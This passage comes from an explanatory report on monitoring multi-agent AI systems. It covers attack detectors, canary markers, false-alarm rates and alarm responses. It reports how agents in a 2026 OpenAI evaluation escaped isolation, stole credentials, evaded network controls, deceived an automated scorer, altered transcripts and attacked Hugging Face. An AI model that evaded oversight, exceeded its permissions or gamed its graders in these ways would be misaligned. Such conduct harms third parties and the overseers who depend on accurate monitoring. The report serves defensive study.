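One of the two case studies, an email assistant, closely resembles the bookkeeping firm. It has one agent that sorts incoming mail, one that summarises it and one that writes replies. One malicious email got the assistant to send false information in the user's name, and another was meant to extract details from the user's calendar. Both attacks passed through the same agents in the same order as legitimate automatic replies, so a map of which agents message each other would have looked normal. SentinelAgent detected the attacks by checking the content of the messages and the agents' requests to tools.

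In the second case study, which used Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents from Microsoft, SentinelAgent detected malicious code hidden in a request for a summary. These cases show that the method can work and give an investigator a readable explanation, but a few staged attacks can't establish how often it would miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. Its language models can also make the mistakes described earlier for judges, including being misled by the text they check.

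### Newer models and an independent test

The developers of each system chose the tests described so far, and most of the agents ran on models from 2024. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) is a more independent check. It gave teams of agents escape-room puzzles in which each step depends on earlier ones, and the software stored the right answer to every step. The teams ran on five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tested 25 detectors on 17,180 recorded actions, about a fifth of which were wrong.

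Detectors trained without labelled errors did poorly. The best of them, a general graph method called DOMINANT, reached an AUC of 70%. BlindGuard was among the 25, so if Ma and colleagues trained it only on normal runs, as its developers intended, it scored no higher than 70%. DOMINANT had scored below 50% in several of Miao and colleagues' tests, which is another sign that rankings don't carry over between set-ups.

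Labels helped considerably. G-Safeguard reached 80% with 5% of the errors labelled and 83% with all of them labelled. But XGBoost, a standard classifier that doesn't use the graph, reached 88% with full labels. The graph may therefore matter less than labelled examples, at least for this kind of error.

The detectors did little better than chance, with an average AUC of 51%, when an agent chose the wrong puzzle to work on next, a mistake that affects the long-term plan but looks reasonable at the time. They were also slightly worse at finding the first error in a chain than at finding the same kind of error on its own, while errors in the middle of a chain were easier to find. An alarm at the firm might therefore point to the coordinator when the problem started with the mail reader.

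MAADBench tests honest mistakes, so it doesn't directly measure how well the detectors find attackers. An attacker's message might stand out more than a mistake, or the attacker might make it blend in. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) points out that G-Safeguard and BlindGuard both assume that malicious and harmless messages have distinguishable vectors. This assumption may not hold in the invoice fraud, even without a clever attacker, because a payment order with a stranger's account number differs from a legitimate one by a few digits, and SentenceBERT would probably give the two almost the same vector.

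Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard against attackers that imitated honest agents, and its AUC stayed between 76% and 84%. This is encouraging, but they tried only one simple form of imitation and acknowledge that a more careful one could succeed. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) tests stricter imitation and looks for signs of compromise in the model's internal activity instead of its messages. This requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents its models usually doesn't have.

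Stronger models may also be harder to detect from their behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that when models were told to escape a weak simulated sandbox, recent models more often got past a monitor given only their actions.

### When the majority is compromised

BlindGuard and XG-Guard compare each agent with the group, so they need most of the group to be honest. Pan and colleagues state this assumption. Suppose three of the five agents in the earlier example are compromised and send (0, 4), while the two honest agents send (4, 0). If the detector compares only the agents' own vectors, each compromised agent has an average similarity of 0.6 to the group and each honest agent has 0.4, so the detector would cut off the honest agents.

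A few compromised agents can persuade enough of the others to form a majority. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests without a defence, the share of DeepSeek-V3 agents that gave wrong or malicious answers rose from 24% to 76% in three rounds. A detector that compares agents with one another therefore has to act early. If all the agents read a file containing an injection, most of them could be compromised at once, and the detector would have no chance to act early.

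An operator also wouldn't know how many agents to flag. On an ordinary day none of the firm's agents is compromised, so a system that always flags three would raise three false alarms. Miao and colleagues also tried flagging every agent whose score passed a set threshold. The results were similar in chains and trees, but in star and random networks, false memories misled 15% to 16% of agents, compared with about 9% when the number of suspects was fixed.

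### What the firm can compare

Most of these tests used groups in which every agent worked on the same question, so an honest agent's message was likely to resemble the others. The firm's agents have different jobs, so a payment order and a letter to a customer should have different vectors. A detector that looked only for messages unlike the rest might routinely flag the agent that writes the letters. Training on the firm's own normal runs might help the detector account for such differences, but BlindGuard's final score still favours agents that are alike.

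Comparing each agent with its own history would make more sense. The firm could store the vectors of the mail reader's past summaries alongside the emails they came from, and look for new summaries that differ more from their emails than usual. This might reveal a mail reader that had started calling one supplier's invoices urgent. Omissions would be harder to find, because a reminder that the mail reader never summarises has no summary vector to compare. To find them, the monitor would have to check the list of incoming emails against the list of summaries.

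The firm would need to rebuild this history whenever it changed an agent's instructions or model. Pan and colleagues warn that model providers may update their models without notice, which can make a detector unreliable. A change in all the agents' behaviour at once would suggest an update, though a shared file containing an injection could cause the same change.

The firm also runs two mail readers, one for each client, and a trusted monitor could compare their behaviour. It could make a rough comparison using only message counts and error rates, so each client's text would stay in its own log. But with only two agents there is no majority, so the monitor could report that they had begun to differ, though not which one had changed.

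## How is a breach of isolation between agents detected?

The firm's two mail readers serve different clients, so their summaries should share little beyond routine phrases. If an invoice number from client A's mail turns up in a summary for client B, information has passed between the two teams in violation of the separation rule. A monitor can find evidence of a breach like this, but it can't prove that the teams are isolated, because noninterference also depends on what would happen in runs that never took place.

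### Signs that information has crossed

| Signal | Example in the firm | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted connection across the boundary | Client A's records agent tries to reach client B's server | An agent, or software it started, tried to cross | Whether anything got across, or whether a setting was simply wrong |
| Unexpected write to a shared store | A file with no business purpose appears in the software cache | Somebody may be leaving information there | Whether anyone on the other side read it |
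| Unusual use of credentials | Somebody opens client B's mailbox with client A's login | A login has gone beyond its job | Which agent did it, if several share the login |
| Planted marker on the wrong side | A code from client A's files appears in client B's logs | Information crossed | Who carried it |
| Matching content in independent runs | Both teams' letters contain the same unusual error | The two runs may have a common source | Whether the teams were in contact or only used the same model or document |

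Attempts to make forbidden connections are the easiest to record, because a firewall can log the connections it blocks. Many of these are harmless, such as a program checking for updates. More seriously, two teams of agents can exchange information through a server that both are allowed to use, so a log with no blocked connections is weak evidence that the teams are isolated.

An unexpected write to the shared cache suggests that an agent is sending a message, but the monitor also has to record which agents read the entry. Ordinary caching can look like an exchange of messages, because the cache keeps a copy of what one team downloads and then serves it to the other team. The monitor can tell the two apart by checking whether the entry is a genuine software package.

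Credential use can reveal a breach of isolation even when every connection was permitted. But if someone uses a stolen login for its normal purpose at a normal hour, the activity may not look unusual.

Matching content is the hardest to interpret, because copies of the same model often produce the same text without any contact. If one run in five chooses a certain file name, two independent runs will both choose it one time in 25. The firm could measure these rates by running copies of its agents on computers that share nothing.

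Agents can also have the same idea independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an agent at OpenAI that set up a mailbox where other agents could leave replies. About five hours later another agent did the same, apparently without knowing of the first. The investigators could tell that a later agent had copied the idea only because its written reasoning mentioned a mailbox it had just looked at.

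### The marker test on the two client teams

A planted marker avoids this problem because its content is too unlikely to occur twice by chance. Security teams often call such a marker a canary. The firm could test its two teams as follows:

1. Software generates a random code of eight letters and digits for each place the firm wants to test. A language model shouldn't invent the codes, since another copy of it might invent the same ones.
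2. The firm searches client B's logs for every code, to confirm that none is there already.
3. It plants three codes on client A's side, in material that the agents handle but that can't set off a payment or a letter.
4. It plants a fourth code on client B's side, to check that the search works.
5. It then searches client B's logs every day, including the requests to the agents' models, the files they open and the letters they send.

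| Code | Where the firm plants it | What it means in client B's logs |
|---|---|---|
| 4QZ8M1TX | An invented customer's entry in client A's customer file | Customer data has left client A's side |
| K7W2R9PD | A newsletter sent to client A's mailbox | Text from client A's mail has left client A's side |
| V3N6H0YB | A file in client A's part of the shared folder | Client B's team can probably open client A's files |
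| H5T1C8GE | A newsletter sent to client B's mailbox | The search works |

Suppose the string V3N6H0YB appears on Thursday in a request to the model behind client B's writer agent. The writer could have opened the file containing the string directly, without any action by client A's agents, so the firm should first check the folder's permissions.

The code K7W2R9PD would need a different explanation. Client B's team has no access to client A's mailbox, so either one of client A's agents passed the code on or a shared system, such as a backup, copied it. The firm can trace the recorded dependencies back from the request in which the code first appeared. If they lead to an entry in the software cache, the code probably reached client B's team through the cache.

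A match is very unlikely to occur by chance. There are 36⁸ possible codes, or about 2.8 trillion. Even if client B's logs contained 100 million characters of random letters and digits, a given code would have about a one in 28,000 chance of appearing. But a match doesn't prove that an agent was responsible, since an employee may have pasted the text into the wrong window.

Finding no match is much weaker evidence. Suppose client A's file has 1,000 entries, ten of them marked. If somebody copies 100 entries at random, there is about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one is marked. If they copy only one entry, the chance is 1%.

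Rewording can also remove a marker, and the marker search in the AgentLeak tests missed most of the leaks. A marker placed in an account number should survive better than one in a sentence, because an agent has to copy the number exactly to use it. Some leaks, such as the one through the slot server's numbers, involve no copied text and so would carry no marker.

The test fits well with the firm's decision to keep a separate log for each client. Whoever searches client B's logs needs only the list of codes, so nobody has to put the two clients' text in one place.

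### How isolated agents at OpenAI came to share a message board

The best-documented breach of isolation between agents took place at OpenAI in 2026, and OpenAI published a technical report on it in August. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to limit what each could reach. Many had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software from a shared package server that OpenAI ran. Many also used the same login.

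The exchanges began during training. On 12 May an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began to find such notes and add their own. Doing so required only the login that OpenAI had given them.

Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using this message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find which services answer. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They found that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

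Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before that alert. On 4 July their activity overloaded it. Responders took it offline the next day after finding signs of the compromise. They had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The first message on the rebuilt server appeared at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, about two and a half days after the rebuild. Later that evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started another board, which soon became the main one. Wijk and colleagues found that 53 agents posted 1,188 messages there in the first three hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model, and about 5% GPT-5.6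 Sol.

The two reports differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI says they were looking online for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could deceive it.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not know for a week that its own agents were responsible.

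At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests connected to the package server. Responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. An attacker with such credentials may be able to interfere with a monitor or its records.

### Which signals existed, and who received them

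| Date | Signal | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Staff saw an agent using the board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | No response that OpenAI reports |
| 27 June | Port sweep | Security responders and on-call staff | They found the board but let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Server outage | Incident responders | They rebuilt the server |
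| 9 July | Network controls refused an agent's connection to the internet | Nobody that OpenAI names | The agent found another way out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement | OpenAI, as a customer | OpenAI asked about its own data |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests | Security responders | They stopped the evaluation |
| 20 July | The same stolen credentials in both companies' investigations | OpenAI and Hugging Face | They connected the two cases |

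The automated alerts in OpenAI's account concerned side effects, such as a network sweep or a server that stopped responding. None was about agents exchanging messages, even though the messages were the earlier and far more common sign.

The volume alone should have been noticeable. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1.1 million board entries between 7 and 13 July, a number that was so high because a single file could take up hundreds or thousands of entries. Averaged from the start of the main board, that is more than two entries a second. The investigators also sampled the other entries in the same part of the server and had the impression that fewer than 5% came from ordinary use.

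A monitor that compared this traffic with normal package downloads would probably have raised an alarm, but only if its baseline came from before 20 April, when agents first wrote an unexpected file to the server. With a baseline from June, the monitor would have treated the board as normal.

The alerts also reached different people. The responders who investigated the port sweep found the board on 27 June, and another team had known about board activity for a month. Yet OpenAI reports that when staff rebuilt the server on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know the board existed or recognize the importance of the exchanges. OpenAI's account doesn't explain where the information stopped.

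The repair addressed the server's security but left the agents able to communicate. Responders removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators and restricted what they could request. The rebuild also erased the old messages. But all the agents still used one server that didn't isolate its users from one another. Wijk and colleagues explain that the minimal permissions needed to install software were enough to post on the board.

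Erasing the messages also didn't undo what the model had learned. The internal research model had trained while the earlier board was in use, and OpenAI found that the training had reinforced the habit of improvising such channels. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July. Cleaning a shared store may therefore fail to restore isolation if a model has been trained on runs that used the store.

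Each alert also had an explanation that made it seem like a separate problem. A port sweep is unsurprising in an evaluation where agents are supposed to attack software, and an outage can look like a server fault. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had resorted to forbidden strategies to solve hard tasks.

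This may explain the on-call advice of 27 June, but OpenAI gives no reason for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the company's report for omitting its employees' reasoning. There may also have been pressure to continue. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, two employees had warned top executives months earlier. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

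Matching content finally connected the cases. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. The credentials worked much like planted markers, because two companies are very unlikely to find the same ones by chance.

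OpenAI might have connected the signals sooner if it had kept one record of everything unusual on the package server, whichever team noticed it. The responders on 27 June could then have found the observation from May, and those who rebuilt the server a week later could have found both the May and June entries.

The finding of 27 June, that agents supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages, was enough on its own to establish a breach of isolation. OpenAI's staff knew about it two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the company as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them, though failure to act is the more accurate description of what happened in June.

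### Signals that were missing

OpenAI's report mentions no planted markers before the incident. The company is now adding "deception-based tripwires", a term that usually covers decoys such as fake files and logins. Decoy logins might well have exposed the board, where an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July for others to use. If OpenAI had left a different fake login in each sandbox, an agent's attempt to use one from another sandbox would have shown that the two agents had been in contact.

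Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack. They found none, though between three and six agents considered it. Some agents thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. An operator could provide a reporting tool, but nobody has tested whether these agents would have used one.

In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had a larger reasoning budget. An operator who can't watch every run closely could start with long runs on tasks that no model has solved. This would help only with agents that break isolation because they are stuck, since a compromised agent could do so during an easy task.

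### Would monitoring the agents' reasoning have caught it?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read it during training and evaluations. Before the incident in which agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI had focused this kind of monitoring on internal coding work. OpenAI states that its current system would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

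The monitor could plausibly have raised an alarm before agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. That happened at 04:38 on 11 July, about 60 hours after the first message on the rebuilt server, so an alarm raised 36 hours after that message would still have given about a day's notice.

The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. One began, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Even the agents that wanted to hide their cheating from the automated scorer showed little interest in disguising their reasoning.

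However, OpenAI makes the claim in hindsight and describes no test of it. OpenAI does report preliminary experiments with a different monitor, which reviews proposed actions. On recorded runs from the incident, that monitor would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The company also says that hindsight has made its reviews of past runs better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the same knowledge went into the current monitor, its success on this incident would be weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

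There is some evidence that such monitors mainly find what they are told to look for. Wijk and colleagues used language models to scan transcripts for deception, and an early scan missed one form that a later, more specific scan found.

OpenAI also gives no false positive rate. The July evaluation involved tens of thousands of agents assigned to break into software, so a monitor would have had to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones. If the monitor had also flagged hundreds of harmless runs, the alert about the message board might not have stood out.

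A more serious doubt is whether staff would have prevented the breach even with more warning. On 27 June, people received an alert, investigated it, found the board and let the evaluation continue. A page on 9 July could have had the same result. OpenAI has since changed what staff must do after a severe alert, and any benefit would depend on that procedure as much as on the monitor.

The claim may be too modest in one respect, because the current monitoring also covers training, where the first note appeared on 12 May. If a monitor had caught that note, OpenAI would have had two months to act.

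### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that wanting AI companies to keep inviting outside investigators influenced some of their judgements in drafting and editing.

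The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data studied came from 7 July or later. OpenAI's safeguards and its response were outside the agreed scope, and the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published. They therefore didn't check the claim about monitoring. The history of missed alerts in May, June and early July rests almost entirely on OpenAI's account.

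The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or question the internal research model, but they could ask for more data. For their first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the agents' activity on the board. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for a single piece of text associated with the main board, which produced 1,196 transcripts.

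To test how complete this larger collection was, the investigators picked 100 board messages at random and traced 99 of them to agents in the collection. They concluded that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, although with a sample this small the true share could be slightly under 95%. Because many transcripts had gaps, the investigators estimated that the collection contained a little over 90% of the activity.

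A search for one fixed piece of text found most of the participants, whereas an earlier search for signs of an attack had missed many, although OpenAI may not have intended that earlier search to be complete. This is the best evidence from the incident that matching content can be a practical signal. However, the investigators could search for the text only because they already knew about the board.

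The copy of the board may also be unreliable. Agents had held administrator access to the server before OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, so the investigators can't rule out that agents had changed or deleted messages. The copy also doesn't cover other places where agents communicated, including other parts of the server and outside services, though the investigators think these carried a small minority of the relevant exchanges. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, but OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

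The investigators had to rely on AI for most of the analysis because there was so much material. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, the analysis didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description. The investigators saw no sign that their agents were lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They checked samples of the analysis by hand, but it ran to well over a thousand pages.

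## How many alarms are false, and what should an alarm set off?

On 27 June OpenAI's staff received a correct alarm and let the run continue. Most operators will more often face false alarms. Attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm grows to 1,000 agents that exchange a million messages a day, ten of them malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9.5 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that any one alarm is true:

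share of true alarms = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of messages that are malicious (0.00001), *d* is the detection rate (0.95) and *f* is the false positive rate (0.01). The result is 0.00095, so about one alarm in 1,050 is for a malicious message.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.1% |
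| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

Catching more attacks hardly changes these shares. A detector that found all ten malicious messages would raise, on average, only half a true alarm more per day, and it would still raise 10,000 false ones.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same argument about ordinary computer networks. Its example is a site with a few dozen computers that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be true.

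Even the detector in the last row of the table may raise so many false alarms that staff would learn to ignore it. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he drew on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He concluded that if half the alarms were false, most operators would already have lost faith in the device.

The detectors described earlier that interpret messages have false positive rates far above the one in that row. Anthropic's two-stage judge wrongly flagged 0.4% of real actions, which would mean 4,000 false alarms per million. A very low rate is also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that a detector's false positive rate is at most 0.001%, the firm would have to run it on about 300,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

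A smaller firm has fewer alarms but the same ratio of false alarms to real ones. With 1,000 messages a day, the detector in the first row raises ten false alarms a day. A malicious message arrives about once every 100 days, after staff have dismissed about 1,000 false alarms.

### Judging conversations or agents instead of messages

The firm can reduce false alarms by judging whole conversations instead of single messages, because the detector then makes fewer judgements. Suppose the firm's million messages form 50,000 conversations of 20 messages, and the ten malicious messages are in ten different conversations. With the same error rates as before, the detector raises 500 false alarms and 9.5 true ones. About 2% of its alarms are then true, 20 times the previous share.

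This works only if the detector evaluates the conversation as a whole. If it flags a conversation whenever any of its 20 messages looks suspicious, its false positive rate per conversation rises to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, and the firm still gets about 9,100 false alarms.

Counting flags per agent helps most when one agent sends all the malicious messages. Each agent sends 1,000 messages a day, so a harmless one collects about ten false flags. A compromised agent that sent all ten malicious messages would collect about 19. If the firm raises an alarm at 20 flags, about three harmless agents will reach the limit by chance each day, and the compromised one will reach it about half the time, so roughly one alarm in eight will be true. But the firm may have to wait all day for the count to build up, and it will miss an attack spread over ten agents. Agents that handle bank details all day would also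 collect more false flags, so each agent would need its own limit.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested how well several language models judge whole runs, using transcripts of agents at work that people had labelled for misbehaviour. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all the agents that had cheated on a task and about 80% of those that had hidden their abilities. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are not yet suitable where an operator has to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

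The second use also depends on the base rate. A 5% false positive rate on the firm's 50,000 conversations produces about 2,500 false alarms a day. Chance typically moves that number up or down by about 50, so alarms from ten malicious conversations would be too few to notice in the daily total.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a monitor that reviews whole runs can produce a manageable number of alarms. AI News reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's monitor had raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, and none at the highest severity, over tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents. But a low count can also mean that the monitor misses many problems. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often its monitor missed problems on real traffic.

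### Requiring two signals

The firm could also raise an alarm only when two detectors agree. If each has a 1% false positive rate and their mistakes are independent, both will flag about one harmless message in 10,000, which cuts false alarms from 10,000 a day to 100. The detection rate also falls, from 95% to about 90% (0.95 × 0.95), so the firm catches about nine of the ten malicious messages.

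Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose one detector flags messages about changed bank details and the other flags account numbers missing from the supplier file. A harmless message from a supplier that really has changed banks will set off both. If the second detector flags 30% of the harmless messages that the first one flags, 3,000 false alarms remain, 30 times as many as multiplying the two rates would give. Two language-model judges are likely to overlap too, as the three judges in the AgentLeak study did.

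Signals from different sources are a better choice. For example, a judge's reading of a message and a kernel record of which files the sender opened are less likely to both be wrong about the same message. Both could still produce more false alarms at the end of a quarter, when agents do more unusual work of every sort.

Requiring the signals to agree also misses any attack that produces only one of them. In the invoice fraud, no agent wrote to a new correspondent, so a firm that required a new correspondent as the second signal would never catch it. It is safer to use the second signal to decide which alarms staff examine first.

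### Checking before or after delivery

A monitor that checks a message before delivery can prevent the harm, but every message has to wait for the check. If a check takes two seconds, the four exchanges in the invoice case take eight seconds longer, which nobody would notice. A job with 300 exchanges, one after another, would take ten minutes longer. A check may also give no answer. Two of the models Hall and Thompson tried, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. The firm has to decide whether to deliver a message in that case, which lets it through unchecked, or hold it, which means a fault in the judge stops the firm's work.

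Checking messages after delivery avoids the wait and lets the monitor use a slower model that reads the whole conversation. But the agents keep working in the meantime, and at a million messages a day, they deliver about 21,000 in half an hour.

OpenAI offers customers this kind of checking for their own agents. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions in parallel with its work and can stop a conversation. An action may take effect before the conversation is stopped, and stopping doesn't undo it. For some types of request, the system only sends an alert. When it does report that it has registered a block, that doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. OpenAI therefore tells customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

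The firm can check some messages before delivery and others afterwards. It should check an order to the bank before delivery, because a payment is hard to recover. It can check the mail reader's summaries afterwards, as long as it finishes before anything irreversible happens. If a summary is malicious, the firm can use the record of dependencies to find every later message that the summary may have influenced, and hold the ones that still matter.

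### What it costs to judge every message

Prices for language models vary widely, so the figures here are round assumptions. Suppose a judge reads 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per message, covering the rule, the message and some context, and writes 100 tokens in reply. At 1 euro per million tokens read and 5 euros per million written, each check costs 0.25 cents, so a million checks a day cost 2,500 euros.

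Alternatively, the firm could first run a small classifier that costs 20 euros per million messages. Suppose it passes 5% of all messages to the judge, including 90% of the malicious ones. Staff take five minutes to review each alarm.

| Daily result | Judge reads everything | Classifier first |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the judge reads | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Computing cost | 2,500 euros | 145 euros |
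| Malicious messages caught, out of ten | 9.5 | about 8.6 |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 500 at best |
| Staff time on false alarms | 833 hours | 42 hours at best |

The last two rows are marked "at best" because they assume that the judge is wrong about 1% of the messages it receives from the classifier. Those messages already look suspicious, so the judge will probably be wrong more often. In the worst case, the classifier passes on every harmless message that the judge would have flagged, and all 10,000 false alarms remain.

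At 40 euros an hour, 833 hours of staff time cost about 33,000 euros a day, 13 times the cost of the judge. The classifier saves 2,355 euros a day on computing but misses about one more malicious message a day. If that message led to a fraudulent payment of 4,800 euros, as in the invoice case, the loss would exceed the saving on computing, though the saving in staff time might cover it.

Large developers also check in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. The later stages are a model that reviews the run, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people. Constantin reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) that OpenAI's new safeguards still add about 20% to the computing power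 required.

A detailed investigation costs much more than a routine check. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $300 worth of model time per transcript to investigate the July incident.

### Five responses and what each can break

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that an alarm prevents harm only if it triggers a response, such as an automated safeguard or a human review. The table lists five responses, from mildest to most severe.

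| Response | What it does if the alarm is true | What it breaks if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a message | Keeps the order from reaching the payments agent | The job waits, or another agent carries on without the information |
| Require human approval | Gives a person the chance to find the wrong account number | It interrupts somebody, and repeated needless requests lead people to approve by reflex |
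| Withdraw a credential | Keeps the agent out of the payment tool | Every job that needs the login fails, and all agents that share it lose access |
| Cut one agent's links | Keeps the agent from passing on instructions | That agent's work stops, and so does the whole team's if it is the coordinator |
| Stop the run | Halts every agent in it | Work in progress is lost, and a restart may repeat a payment that had already gone out |

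The more likely an alarm is to be true, the more severe a response it justifies. Suppose a response does harm *C* if the alarm is false and prevents harm *H* if it is true. On average, responding is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is true is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*).

In the invoice case, *H* is 4,800 euros. If holding and reviewing a message costs 4 euros, it is justified when the chance that the alarm is true is above 0.08%. Stopping one client's team might cost 1,200 euros in lost work, so the chance would have to be above 20%. With a false positive rate of 1%, about 0.1% of alarms are true, which is just enough to justify holding the message. With a rate of 0.001%, the firm could reasonably stop the team at every alarm.

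The case for holding the message assumes that the reviewer always recognises the fraud. If tired reviewers recognise only half of frauds, holding a fraudulent message prevents an average loss of 2,400 euros, so holding a flagged message is worthwhile only if the chance that it is fraudulent is above 0.17%. The detector in the first row no longer meets that standard.

It makes sense to start with the mildest response that prevents the harm. The firm can hold the order to the bank while it compares the account number with the supplier file, and only then decide whether to cut off the mail reader.

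Severe responses can also be hard to carry out fully. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories on the package server that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and blocked the evaluation from running. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but on 29 July it shut down another saved version it had since found. Withdrawing a single login would have achieved little, because agents could by then issue themselves new ones.

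### Why a blocked action isn't a safe outcome

Even a correct block leaves the agent with an unfinished task. The clearest evidence of this problem is the τ-Bench study described earlier, where a monitor blocked nearly all unsafe actions, but in most settings agents seldom completed a task both correctly and safely. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax" in their August 2026 survey.

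Dantas and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the safe success rate, the number of tasks completed correctly without breaking a rule, divided by all tasks. This rate can be very low even when a monitor blocks nearly all violations. If the firm's monitor stopped 94 of 100 bad orders, the firm would still need to know what the agents did next in those 94 jobs.

The survey rates the τ-Bench study at moderate risk of bias and gives seven of its own nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. Another study it covers found that monitoring cut unsafe actions by household agents by 65%, but such monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. This limit fits the explanation that agents find other unsafe routes, since a monitor that checks one step at a time doesn't check the whole route.

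The right response to a block depends on whether the agent has a permitted way to finish the job. If the payments agent has skipped an approval, the monitor can prompt it to get one and try again. If the account number came from a stranger, retrying cannot fix that, and the job should go to a person. OpenAI similarly advises customers not to retry work automatically after its monitoring stops a conversation, and to have someone compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. OpenAI provides no general way to resume such a conversation, so a false alarm can mean starting again.

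### OpenAI's alert and pause procedure

After the July incident, OpenAI connected its monitors to a system that notifies security and research staff. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and whoever receives the page may end the experiment. If the teams can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

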